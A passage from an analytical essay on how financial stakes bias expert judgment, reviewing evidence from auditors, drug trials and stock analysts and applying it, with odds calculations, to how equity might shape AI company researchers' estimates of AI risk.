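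Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but this comparison wasn't randomised. The changes also support each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe an auditor paid a flat fee.

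Despite these results, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of auditors like these. Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, and bond issuers often pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

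### Committing to outcomes in advance

Preregistration limits what a researcher with a financial stake can do with the results, though it leaves the stake in place. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *PLOS ONE*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. The national trial registry opened in 2000, and researchers had publicly named the main outcome of every later trial in advance.

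Without that commitment, investigators can measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever looks best. If a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will show a significant benefit by luck. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of these trials might have looked successful, much like the earlier ones.

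But registration may not have caused the whole drop. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over these decades, so a new treatment had less room to help. The institute may have moved on to harder questions after testing the most promising treatments. Standards for running and reporting trials were also rising. There were no unregistered trials after 2000 for comparison, and the estimates are imprecise because only 19 trials in total were successful.

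These trials also had public funding, and Kaplan and Irvin found no link between company co-sponsorship and success. If preregistration did reduce bias here, much of that bias probably came from investigators' hopes for their own ideas. Better evidence on company stakes comes from Oostrom, who found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after journals required registration.

The latest guidelines for trials ask for more than registration. Hróbjartsson and colleagues set out what a trial's plan should contain in SPIRIT 2025, including:

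- how much authority the sponsor has over the design, analysis and reporting
- the conflicts of interest of the principal investigators and steering committee
- the reason for choosing the comparison treatment
- whether the committee that monitors the data is independent of the sponsor
- who can decide to stop the trial early.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a published trial report should include. Authors should say where readers can find the original plan, the data and the statistical code, and explain any outcomes or analyses they added after the trial began. The item on sharing data is new.

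Both guidelines set standards for transparency but don't prescribe how to run a trial. An investigator who owns shares in the drug's maker can comply by disclosing them. Journals' endorsement of earlier versions of CONSORT was associated with more complete reports, but completeness isn't a measure of bias. The new versions appeared in April 2025, so there has been little time to evaluate them.

### Duties and separation in finance

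According to research that Cain cites, US stock analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade, the same research found, the ratio was 50 to 1. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who covered it still recommended buying.

In 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their analysts had misled investors. The settlement barred the banks from tying analysts' pay to investment-banking business and restricted contact between analysts and bankers. Barber and colleagues (2006), in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, found that the share of "buy" recommendations fell from 74% in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003, while the share of "sell" recommendations rose from 2% to 17%. These figures overstate the settlement's effect, because share prices collapsed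 over the same period and much of the change came before the settlement.

More informative evidence comes from a comparison between banks. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, found that analysts at the banks in the settlement became much less biased towards their employers' clients, while analysts at other banks remained biased. The settlement banks were also under more public scrutiny, so separation may not explain all of the improvement.

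A fiduciary duty may leave advisers' commissions unchanged. Only some US states impose this duty on brokers, and Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi used this difference to study sales of annuities, which are retirement products sold by insurers. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, they estimated that the duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. That gain is useful but small compared with the 3 points a year by which the Canadian advisers' clients fell short. Those advisers bought the same funds for themselves, so many could have accepted a fiduciary duty without changing their advice.

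### Which safeguards work against sincere bias

This table ranks the safeguards by how good the evidence is that they reduce bias, starting with the best:

| Safeguard | Main evidence | Does it work against sincere bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assignment and pay, with back-checks | Field experiment | Probably, if someone can measure the truth soon |
| Limits on sales visits | Comparison of doctors before and after, with outside controls | Yes, but the effect is modest |
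| Separating analysts from bankers, and fiduciary duties | Comparisons between banks and between states | Separation may; a duty alone probably does little |
| Disclosure of a stake the expert can refuse | Laboratory experiments, with weak support from US doctors | Yes, if the expert refuses it before forming a view |
| Preregistration | Comparisons of earlier and later trials | Yes, in analysis and reporting |
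| Limits on ownership | Counts of financial ties only | It should, but nobody has tested it |
| Disclosure of a stake the expert keeps | Experiments with small or harmful effects | Probably not |

The Gujarat auditors faced a penalty for inaccuracy, which deters lying and gives a sincere expert a reason to be careful. But the debaters who could win 50 euros for accuracy still favoured their own side. It may have mattered more that the auditors no longer had a client to please, since Moore and colleagues found that even an imaginary client made auditors more lenient.

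The timing of a safeguard also matters. The advisers in Gneezy and colleagues' study were less biased if they learned of the commission only after judging the investments. The Canadian advisers kept buying expensive funds even after leaving the industry. Making an expert sell her shares after years of work on a product may therefore come too late to change what she believes.

Experts who can't avoid a stake might be less biased if they are asked to argue against their own position. In the lawsuit experiments, participants who listed the weaknesses of their own case made much less biased guesses, but nobody seems to have tested this on experts with large financial stakes.

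Back-checks, such as having an engineer measure the same chimney again a week later, are hard to copy when the answer won't be known for years. For example, nobody can measure today whether a new product will cause harm in ten years. An organisation could instead give the decision to someone who has never had a stake in it, though that person may know less about the product.

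## The equity AI researchers hold and how they judge AI risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has given some power to people with no financial stake in the company. A trust with "financially disinterested" trustees can elect a majority of its board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before listing its shares. But Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Nearly all of them own equity, including the researchers who judge how dangerous the models are.

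Mowshowitz also thinks the company's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more powerful ones with little human help. If he is right, a researcher who decides that this is too dangerous to continue would probably make her own shares worth less if she persuaded the company to stop.

### What Anthropic's staff own

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Reuters reports that holders of its stock options then had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. On average, they could buy a share worth roughly $70 for $2.91.

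News reports at the time of the listing put the employees' stake at about $232 billion, or almost $44 million each. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) explains the calculation, which values options on 1.77 billion shares and 1.03 billion restricted stock units at $83 each, then divides the total by 5,300 employees. Subtracting what option holders must pay for their shares would lower the total by only about $5 billion. A bigger problem is that none of the restricted stock units, worth about $85 billion, had vested by the day of the listing. The total also includes equity held by former employees and leaves out shares that employees already owned outright. A more cautious average counts only vested options, which came to about $14 million per current employee at the end of September.

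Anthropic's filing doesn't give the holdings of individual employees, so estimates of the distribution come from outsiders' models. Reuters cites two published estimates, one from Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, and one from Sacra, a research firm. Mint gives more of Hill's figures. Investors who spoke to CNBC estimated only the largest holdings.

| Estimate | Equity counted | Over $1 million | Over $10 million | Over $100 million |
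|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Employees' holdings | 5,100 people | 2,800 people | Nearly 600 people |
| Sacra | Vested equity of current and former employees | 2,800 people | Not given | Not given |
| Investors, via CNBC | Early employees' holdings | Not given | Not given | At least 400 people |

Hill's count of people with more than $1 million is almost twice Sacra's, partly because Sacra counted only vested equity and assumed a slightly lower share price. Reuters couldn't verify either estimate.

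These figures cover all staff and don't show researchers separately. When someone joined may matter more than what they do. In 2024, Anthropic advertised a job managing calendars and expense claims in which equity would be "a major component of the total compensation". According to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026), investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026. An employee who received $1 million of stock at the March 2025 price would have had almost $15 million at the offer price, compared with $1.4 million for one who received it at the May 2026 price. Two researchers doing the same work could therefore have very different stakes.

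The value of these stakes also changes quickly. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. Nine days later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's market value had slipped towards $1 trillion, well below its value at the first close. Someone with $44 million in shares gains or loses $4.4 million when the price moves 10%.

### Selling shares and giving them away

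Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell up to another 35% after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most will have to set the number of shares, the price and the date of their sales in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees.

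Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that Anthropic's seven founders can't sell most of their stock for a year. But each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering. At $83 a share, that is about $280 million, or less than 2% of a founder's holding.

In April 2026, before the listing, Anthropic arranged for selected shareholders, including current and former employees, to sell about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Anyone who could have sold then and didn't was probably confident in the company, or at least willing to gamble. But an employee who sold all she could on the first day of trading would still have had 90% of her equity, so large holdings after the listing are weak evidence of what their owners believe. Selling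 isn't clear evidence of doubt either, since even someone confident in the company has good reason to diversify.

Anthropic also encourages employees to give shares to charity. Those who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to 50% of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one they give. Those who joined later can pledge up to 25%, and the company adds one share for each. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for shares it gave to match its employees' donations.

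Donating shares reduces an employee's personal stake, but it can create another reason to want the share price to rise. Suppose an early employee with 100 vested shares gives 50 to a charity and the company adds 150, so the charity has 200. If the price then rises by $10 before the charity sells, the employee gains $500 and the charity gains $2,000. If she had kept all 100 shares, she would have gained $1,000 and the charity nothing. If she cares a lot about the charity's work, she may want the company to do well even more than she did before donating. This second motive ends once the charity sells the shares.

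Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) describes these pledges as non-binding. Each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion.

### OpenAI and Alphabet

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March. Outsiders can't get figures on employees' equity from a confidential filing, so we can't calculate an average for OpenAI's staff in the same way.

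Google's AI researchers are in a different position, because their equity is in its parent company, Alphabet, which also earns money from search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing. Suppose AI models make up a fifth of a diversified company's value and all of a specialised AI company's value, and new safety rules halve the value of both AI businesses. The diversified company's shares would fall by 10% and the specialised company's by 50%, so a researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 at the first and $1 million at the second. The real difference may be smaller, because Alphabet increasingly uses AI in its other products.

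Employees of large listed companies also generally have more choice about when to sell their shares. A Google researcher who wanted to judge AI risk without a large personal stake could sell her shares soon after they vested, while an Anthropic researcher would have to wait months to sell most of hers.

### Industry ties in AI research

Research on conflicts of interest in AI has mostly counted researchers' ties to industry. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) used software to classify authors' affiliations in 58,687 papers on language technology, the field that produced today's chatbots. They found at least one company author on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Most papers with a company author were collaborations, since only 2.7% of all papers were written by company authors alone. Company authors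 were also more common at the field's leading conferences, appearing on 35% of papers at one of them, compared with 18% at workshops.

Bosten and Kleinberg treat every company affiliation as a conflict of interest. Their measure includes a company engineer who writes about a minor problem in translation, but misses a professor who owns shares in a startup and lists only her university. They also didn't examine whether papers with company authors reached different conclusions. They suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would be a much better test.

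Listed affiliations can miss researchers' ties to companies. In 2024, 17 researchers published an article arguing that governments should demand a high standard of evidence before adopting AI policies that are hard to reverse. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies that regulation might affect. The 17 researchers later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't name the companies.

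Founders usually own large stakes, so this case bears more directly on equity than a count of affiliations does. The finding is good evidence of poor disclosure but only weak evidence of bias. The other 12 authors supported the same argument, and Casper and colleagues don't report undisclosed company ties for them. The five founders may have believed the argument before they started their companies. Casper and colleagues also disagree with the article's argument, which gave them a reason to look for conflicts among its authors.

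Companies can also influence research by filtering which findings they release. In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team after the company allegedly became more reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. If the allegation is true, it would suggest that some employees with equity were willing to reach conclusions that didn't suit the company.

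### Employees who warn about AI

Many people with large stakes in AI companies say publicly that AI is dangerous. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement asking for tools to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), which has a copy of the signatures, lists 1,134 people as of 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's signatories equal about a tenth of the staff it had in September. The list includes recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers.

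Far more signatures came from Anthropic and OpenAI than from Google and Meta, which are much larger. This is some evidence against a strong effect of equity, because if equity mainly made people play down the danger, we might expect fewer signatures from the companies whose shares depend most on AI. But there are other explanations. Most of Google's and Meta's employees don't work on advanced AI. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so they were probably worried long before their shares were worth much.

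Signing also may not have gone against the signatories' financial interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, so employees had little reason to fear that their employers would object. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's position is that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. An industry-wide slowdown could even help the leading companies by protecting them from competitors. However, 267 people signed anonymously, perhaps because they thought signing publicly could harm them.

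Individual employees have gone further. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes several statements from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Drake Thomas, who also works on safety there, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, quit over similar fears.

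Hubinger and Thomas may be sincere, but it isn't clear that such warnings cost them money. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its own prospectus, and investors still wanted several times more shares than were on sale. Some critics consider the warnings marketing, because a company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, since people who leave a company usually give up their unvested equity. But if the most worried employees keep leaving, those who remain will be less worried on average, even if equity hasn't changed anyone's mind.

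Equity could lower a researcher's estimate of the danger even if the estimate remains high. Suppose she would put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if she owned no shares, and owning them lowers her estimate to 15%. Most people would still find 15% alarming and might wrongly conclude that the money hadn't influenced her.

### Whether their own company makes things worse

Equity may influence what employees think of their own company more than how dangerous they think AI is in general. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% needs a reason to keep building AI. Anthropic argues that a careful company can push its rivals to compete on safety. Nobody can observe what the industry would look like without Anthropic, so motivated reasoning could easily affect employees' judgment of whether this strategy works.

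People outside Anthropic often disagree with it. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. We would expect this disagreement if equity made Anthropic's employees too generous to their employer, but it could also arise because employees know more about the company than outsiders do, and because many joined already agreeing with its strategy. Outsiders can have stakes too. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he may benefit if people think the companies need outside checks.

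### Comparing researchers with different stakes

None of this evidence measures whether equity changes how AI researchers judge risk. A survey could show whether company and university researchers disagree, but not whether equity is the reason. People who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to work for the companies, and company researchers may have seen unpublished results that would change anyone's mind.

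Comparing people within one company would be more informative. Suppose Anthropic had given two similar researchers $1 million of stock each, one in February 2026, when investors paid $25.91 a share, and the other in May, when they paid $58.90. At the offer price, the first would have had $3.2 million and the second $1.4 million, a difference unrelated to their opinions. If researchers hired just before a jump in the price consistently became less worried about AI than those hired just after it, and the two groups had similar views when they were hired, equity would be a likely explanation.

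The donation rules would allow a similar test, because employees who joined just before 17 May 2024 receive a much larger match than those who joined just after. In both cases, researchers would need to ask employees for their estimates in private. Whether or not employees own shares, what they say in public may depend on what their colleagues and managers will think.

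## What size of bias the evidence predicts for AI researchers, and where the comparison fails

Nobody has measured how equity affects AI researchers' judgments of risk, so any estimate of its effect has to come from other professions. These are the main results:

| Stake | Judgment | Effect | Design | Kind of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company funds the trial (Oostrom) | How far a drug beats its rival | 0.17 standard deviations further | Same drugs, different funders | Largely institutional, through unpublished trials |
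| Investigator has any tie to the drug's maker (Ahn and colleagues) | Whether the drug works | Odds of a positive trial 3.57 times as high | Comparison of trials, adjusted for funding | Unknown |
| A $13 meal (Agha and Zeltzer) | Which drug to prescribe | 5% more of the promoted drug | Same doctors over time | Probably sincere |
| Ownership of a radiation machine (Jean Mitchell) | How to treat prostate cancer | 16.4 percentage points more radiation, about double | Before and after, with comparison practices | Unknown |
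| Commissions on funds (Linnainmaa and colleagues) | Which funds to buy | Own returns about 3 percentage points a year too low | Advisers' own portfolios | Sincere, but commissions may not be the cause |
| Employer's underwriting business (Malmendier and Shanthikumar) | Whether a share is worth buying | Kinder recommendations, but lower earnings forecasts | Two judgments by the same analysts | Strategic |
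| Bonuses from mortgage bonds (Cheng and colleagues) | Whether to buy more housing | 29 purchases per 100 homeowners, against 20 to 22 | Bankers' own homes | Sincere, but the cause is unclear |
| A job at Google (Cowgill and Zitzewitz) | Whether projects will finish on time | 24 percentage points too optimistic | Bets compared with outcomes | At least partly sincere |
| A job at a central bank (Fabo and colleagues) | How much bond buying raised output | 0.72 percentage points more | Comparison of papers | Possibly institutional |
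| Tobacco industry affiliation (Barnes and Bero) | Whether passive smoking is harmful | Odds of "not harmful" 88 times as high | Comparison of reviews | Institutional or strategic |
| Fees from the audited factory (Duflo and colleagues) | Whether pollution is within the limit | Independent pay and checks cut false passes by about 80% | Random assignment | Mostly strategic |
| A side in a debate (Schwardmann and colleagues) | Whether the facts favour that side | 7 percentage points, or about 0.25 standard deviations | Random assignment | Sincere |

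Averaging these effects would make no sense. Cochrane's handbook advises reviewers to pool studies only if they are similar enough for the result to be meaningful, and a doctor's lunch and a job at a central bank are very different financial stakes. Some of the results also have little to do with belief. The auditors' false readings tell us little about what an AI researcher privately thinks, though they may tell us more about what a company would publish.

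No study in the table combines a large equity stake, random assignment and a measure of private belief.

### Converting standard deviations into odds

To apply an effect in standard deviations to a probability, we first have to turn it into an odds ratio. Chinn (2000) described a simple way to do this for reviewers of medical research. Some studies report patients' average blood pressure, while others report only how many patients had high blood pressure. The number above any cut-off depends on the average and on how widely the readings spread around it, so a change in the average implies a change in the odds of being above the cut-off:

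log odds ratio = effect in standard deviations × π/√3

The logarithm is natural, and π/√3 is about 1.814. Suppose 20% of untreated patients have high blood pressure, and a drug lowers the average by half a standard deviation. The log odds ratio is 0.5 × 1.814, or 0.907, which makes the odds ratio about 2.5. The untreated patients' odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing by 2.5 gives odds of 0.10 for treated patients, so about 9% of them would have high blood pressure.

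The formula assumes that the readings in both groups follow a logistic distribution and vary equally. A logistic distribution looks like a bell curve with slightly more values far from the average. The exact shape matters little unless the probabilities are very small. An ordinary bell curve would still give about 9% in this example.

Applying the formula to one person's probability assumes that a stake shifts all the possibilities that person considers towards safety by the published fraction of their spread. For example, a researcher who is unsure how dangerous AI will be might think 10% of the possibilities are bad enough to count as a catastrophe. But the published effects are fractions of the spread between trials or between people, which may be wider or narrower than the spread of one researcher's uncertainty. The debaters' results show that this difference can matter. If their beliefs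 centred on 50%, a gap of 7 percentage points is an odds ratio of about 1.3, whereas a quarter of a standard deviation converts to almost 1.6.

### A researcher who would otherwise say 10%

Suppose a researcher with no stake would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Her odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Oostrom's effect of 0.17 standard deviations converts to a log odds ratio of 0.308, or an odds ratio of 1.36. If owning shares made her more optimistic by that amount, her odds would fall to 0.111 divided by 1.36, or 0.082, and she would say about 7.5%. If the shares halved her odds, she would say about 5%.

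| Assumed effect of the stake | Odds divided by | 1% becomes | 10% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 standard deviations, as for funded drug trials | 1.36 | 0.7% | 7.5% | 42% |
| Odds halved | 2 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| Same as for investigators' ties (upper range) | 3.57 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 22% |

These figures are only illustrative. Given the uncertainty in Oostrom's estimate alone, the 7.5% could be anywhere from 6.4% to 8.9%. Her estimate also doesn't measure anyone's beliefs, since much of the effect comes from companies leaving trials unpublished.

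However, the experiments on belief produced similar estimates. Opposing debaters differed by a quarter of a standard deviation. If both sides moved equally far from a neutral view, each moved by an eighth of a standard deviation, which would turn 10% into about 8%. In the replication of the lawsuit experiment, plaintiffs and defendants differed by 0.39 standard deviations, and half of that would turn 10% into about 7%.

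No study directly supports halving the odds. Halving them is equivalent to a shift of 0.38 standard deviations, about as large as the whole gap between plaintiffs and defendants in that replication. It is a reasonable guess if we think AI researchers' much larger stakes roughly double the bias.

The estimate of 3% uses the odds ratio for investigators with ties to the drug's maker. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado's odds ratio for authors with shares, 3.53, gives the same estimate. It is best treated as an upper estimate, because the ratio probably reflects more than bias in the investigators' beliefs. *The ties that bind*, an editorial on the study by Ahn and colleagues, notes that earlier studies of trial authors' ties conflicted, perhaps because authors with ties also tend to have industry funding. Ahn and colleagues adjusted for funding, but not for how promising each drug was. They suggest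 that unpublished negative trials could explain part of the gap between investigators with and without ties. Deliberate distortion may also contribute. They cite a 2002 survey of 3,247 US National Institutes of Health scientists in which 15.5% admitted to changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder.

So 10% could fall to between about 3% and 8%, with the better-designed studies giving results near 8%. AI researchers differ from the people in these studies in several ways, some of which would raise the estimate and others lower it.

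### Millions of dollars instead of lunches

The average Anthropic employee's stake of almost $44 million is more than three million times the price of a doctor's lunch. Such a large stake probably increases the bias, but the existing data can't show by how much.

The studies of prescribing suggest that a payment of $44 million would have either a slightly larger effect than a $2,000 fee or a far larger one, depending on how we measure the effect. The fee was worth about 150 times as much as a meal, but it raised prescribing by 6%, compared with 5% for the meal. If the percentage kept growing at that rate with each 150-fold increase in the money, $44 million would raise prescribing by about 9%. But the fee also added six times as many patients as the meal did. If that number kept growing at the same rate, $44 million would add more than 30 times as many patients as the fee.

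Few researchers have studied how people's beliefs respond to assets large enough to change their lives. Schwardmann and colleagues mention a 2007 study by Di Tella and others, in which squatters gained legal ownership of their land more or less by chance. The new owners became more favourable to free markets. The land mattered a great deal to them, but they may also have learned something from owning property, as the Israeli voters may have from their shares.

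On the other hand, money may matter less than people's deeper commitments. In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2022) tested 1,500 Americans and found that moral values influenced their beliefs about facts, but financial incentives did not. If this applies to AI researchers, believing in the company's mission could bias them more than owning its shares. Experimental payments are small, though, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from a $44 million stake.

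Extra money also matters less to people as they get richer. An employee who sold a tenth of the average holding on the first day of trading would have received more than $4 million before tax. She might care much less about the next $4 million, in which case the bias would grow more slowly than the stake.

### Little feedback on forecasts of catastrophe

Google's employees found out within months whether a project had met its deadline. A researcher who thinks that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the next ten years gets no such feedback. A year without a catastrophe fits her forecast, but even someone who put the risk at 10%, spread evenly over the decade, would expect about a 99% chance of getting through each year safely.

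This leaves more room for bias than there was in most of the other cases, and should raise the estimate.

Feedback doesn't always reduce bias, either. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research by Huffman and others on managers who received regular feedback but misremembered it in ways that kept them overconfident. AI researchers get some feedback too, such as when a model behaves badly in a test. But they still have to decide whether the failure is a sign of a worse problem or a fault they can fix, and a motivated researcher could defend either answer.

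### A danger that includes the shareholder

A drug company's shareholders usually don't take the drug, but an AI researcher could die in the catastrophe whose likelihood she is judging. This gives her a strong reason to want to be right, which should lower the estimate of her bias.

I doubt that AI researchers' personal interest in judging the danger correctly reduces their bias by much. The bankers who bought second homes before 2008 and the chief executives who kept most of their wealth in their banks also had good reasons to want to be right. One researcher among thousands can seldom prevent a catastrophe by forecasting it correctly, so being right may do little to keep her safe. Believing that the danger is small would let her keep a job she likes and sleep better. Schwardmann and colleagues cite two studies in which some people avoided tests for serious diseases, apparently because they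 feared the result, even though knowing it would have helped them.

The motive to be accurate should be stronger for someone whose judgment decides whether a model is released, and when the risk is an accident that would damage the company but that its shareholders would survive. Shares in an AI company would probably fall sharply if its model caused a disaster, so equity gives staff a financial reason to prevent accidents that the public could trace to the company. The risk of extinction adds no further financial deterrent, because no shareholders would be alive to bear the loss.

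### Overstating what AI can do

A higher estimate of danger doesn't always lower the share price, because investors pay more for a company whose technology they think is powerful, and powerful AI is probably more dangerous. Equity could therefore bias a researcher towards overstating what AI will soon be able to do and understating how much harm it will cause.

Suppose that without a stake, an AI researcher would give powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives. Multiplying the two gives a 10% chance that it arrives in that time and causes a catastrophe. If owning shares doubles her odds of arrival, the 50% becomes 67%. If it also halves her odds of catastrophe given arrival, the 20% becomes 11%. Her overall estimate is now 7.4%, still quite close to 10%, even though both of her judgments have changed a lot.

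Equity may therefore bias estimates of the overall probability of catastrophe less than the calculations above imply, and a survey that asks only for that probability could miss most of the bias. We should expect the bias to be clearest in answers to questions where optimism about the technology and optimism about safety both suit the company, such as whether its safeguards will work on the next model.

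### Opinions formed before the shares were valuable

Many of Anthropic's early employees were worried about AI before their shares were worth much. An opinion held and defended for years should be harder to change than a first impression of a lawsuit, so the estimate of bias should be lower for beliefs about AI in general. Equity also can't explain any optimism those employees had before their shares became valuable.

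Employees' earlier opinions are less likely to protect their judgment of Anthropic itself than their judgment of AI risk. An employee may have spent ten years thinking about whether AI is dangerous, but she already owned shares by the time the company's latest model existed, so she had no earlier opinion of it. Prior commitments also don't always make people more objective. Barron and colleagues found that the influence of values on beliefs depended on people's existing political leanings. Someone who joined because she thought a careful company should build AI first had a reason to think well of the company even before it paid her.

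### Shares that employees can sell

Employees can sell their shares once they have vested and the restrictions on selling end, which should reduce any bias that depends on what they still own. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, Anthropic's prospectus schedules the release of shares in stages that continue past the company's results for the second quarter of 2027. Selling may also come too late to change beliefs that employees have held for years.

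Most employees have to schedule their share sales in advance. This requirement helps prevent insider trading, but it also means a researcher who discovers a serious danger will probably still own most of her shares while she decides whether to report it.

Equity may distract researchers even more once their company is listed, because its share price then changes every day instead of only now and then. Google's employees became more optimistic about their projects on days when the company's share price rose.

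### Whether pledged shares create a conflict of interest

Employees who pledge shares to charity may still want the share price to rise for the sake of the causes they support. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this problem when he left Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, to help shape Claude's character at Anthropic. In the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he accepted that refusing equity would remove much of his financial conflict of interest. He planned to take the equity for now, partly because of how much he could donate, and to reconsider once he knew the job better.

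Another Anthropic employee argued in the same discussion that his own equity hardly mattered. He had pledged half of it to charity, but his colleagues owned far more, and much of their money would go to similar causes. He therefore thought he would have 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he owned nothing. He also said he didn't notice his equity influencing him when he argued for things that would cost the company money, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably affected people's views at least ten times as much as equity did.

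His argument about charity is sound within its limits. Suppose an early employee has $10 million of vested shares and pledges half, and the company adds three shares for each one she pledges. Her pledge is then worth $20 million to charity. If all employees' pledges to the same causes total $2 billion, hers is 1% of that. If the share price halves, those causes lose $1 billion, of which only $10 million comes from her pledge. Giving up her equity would therefore leave 99% of her charitable motive in place.

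But this shows that the conflict of interest is hard to remove, not that it is small. An employee who cares about those causes has a much larger stake in Anthropic's share price than her own holding, because her colleagues' shares would fund them too, and she can't sell those shares. The argument also doesn't apply to the half of her own shares that she keeps. If the price halves, she loses $2.5 million of her own money, whatever her colleagues own.

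Someone in the discussion replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one. The research on doctors and auditors supports this. The employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to suspect him, but remained confident that his equity was a tiny part of his bias. His one piece of evidence that didn't rely on introspection was that he would have put much more effort into reducing his taxes if money strongly influenced him. That suggests he doesn't care much about getting richer, though people can neglect their taxes for other reasons.

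Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, made a similar argument in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He thought giving away all her equity wouldn't much reduce his conflict of interest, because he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company run by his wife. Both men may be right that other loyalties matter more than shares. That would be a reason to worry about those loyalties as well as the shares.

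### Why a shared bias doesn't average out

If researchers make unrelated mistakes, averaging their estimates removes most of the error. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 10%, and each of 100 researchers is typically wrong by 5 percentage points, some too high and others too low. The typical error of their average is 5 divided by the square root of 100, or half a percentage point.

Now suppose they all own shares, and that this lowers every estimate by 2.5 points. Their average will be about 7.5%, still give or take half a point. Asking 10,000 shareholders instead of 100 would narrow that margin to a twentieth of a point, but the average would still be about 2.5 points too low.

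The employees might also take their agreement as evidence that they are right. Each would know that many intelligent colleagues had reached a similar answer, but those colleagues have the same stake, and often the same friends and sources of information.

Adding outsiders will usually help more than adding more employees. The outsiders can be biased too, as long as their biases differ from the employees'. A university researcher who has built her career on warning about AI may overestimate the danger, but averaging her estimate with a shareholder's could cancel some of both errors.

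### Decisions near a threshold

A small bias changes a decision only when the unbiased estimate is close to the threshold. Suppose a company will release a model only if its staff put the risk of a serious accident below 5%. If equity lowers their estimates by 0.17 standard deviations, they will put the risk at 24% for a model they would otherwise have put at 30%, and the company still won't release it. A model they would otherwise have put at 1% meets the threshold with or without the bias. The bias changes the decision only for models that unbiased staff would put between 5% and about 6.7%. If equity halves their odds, the upper limit rises to 9.5%, and with the odds ratio for investigators' ties, it rises to almost 16%.

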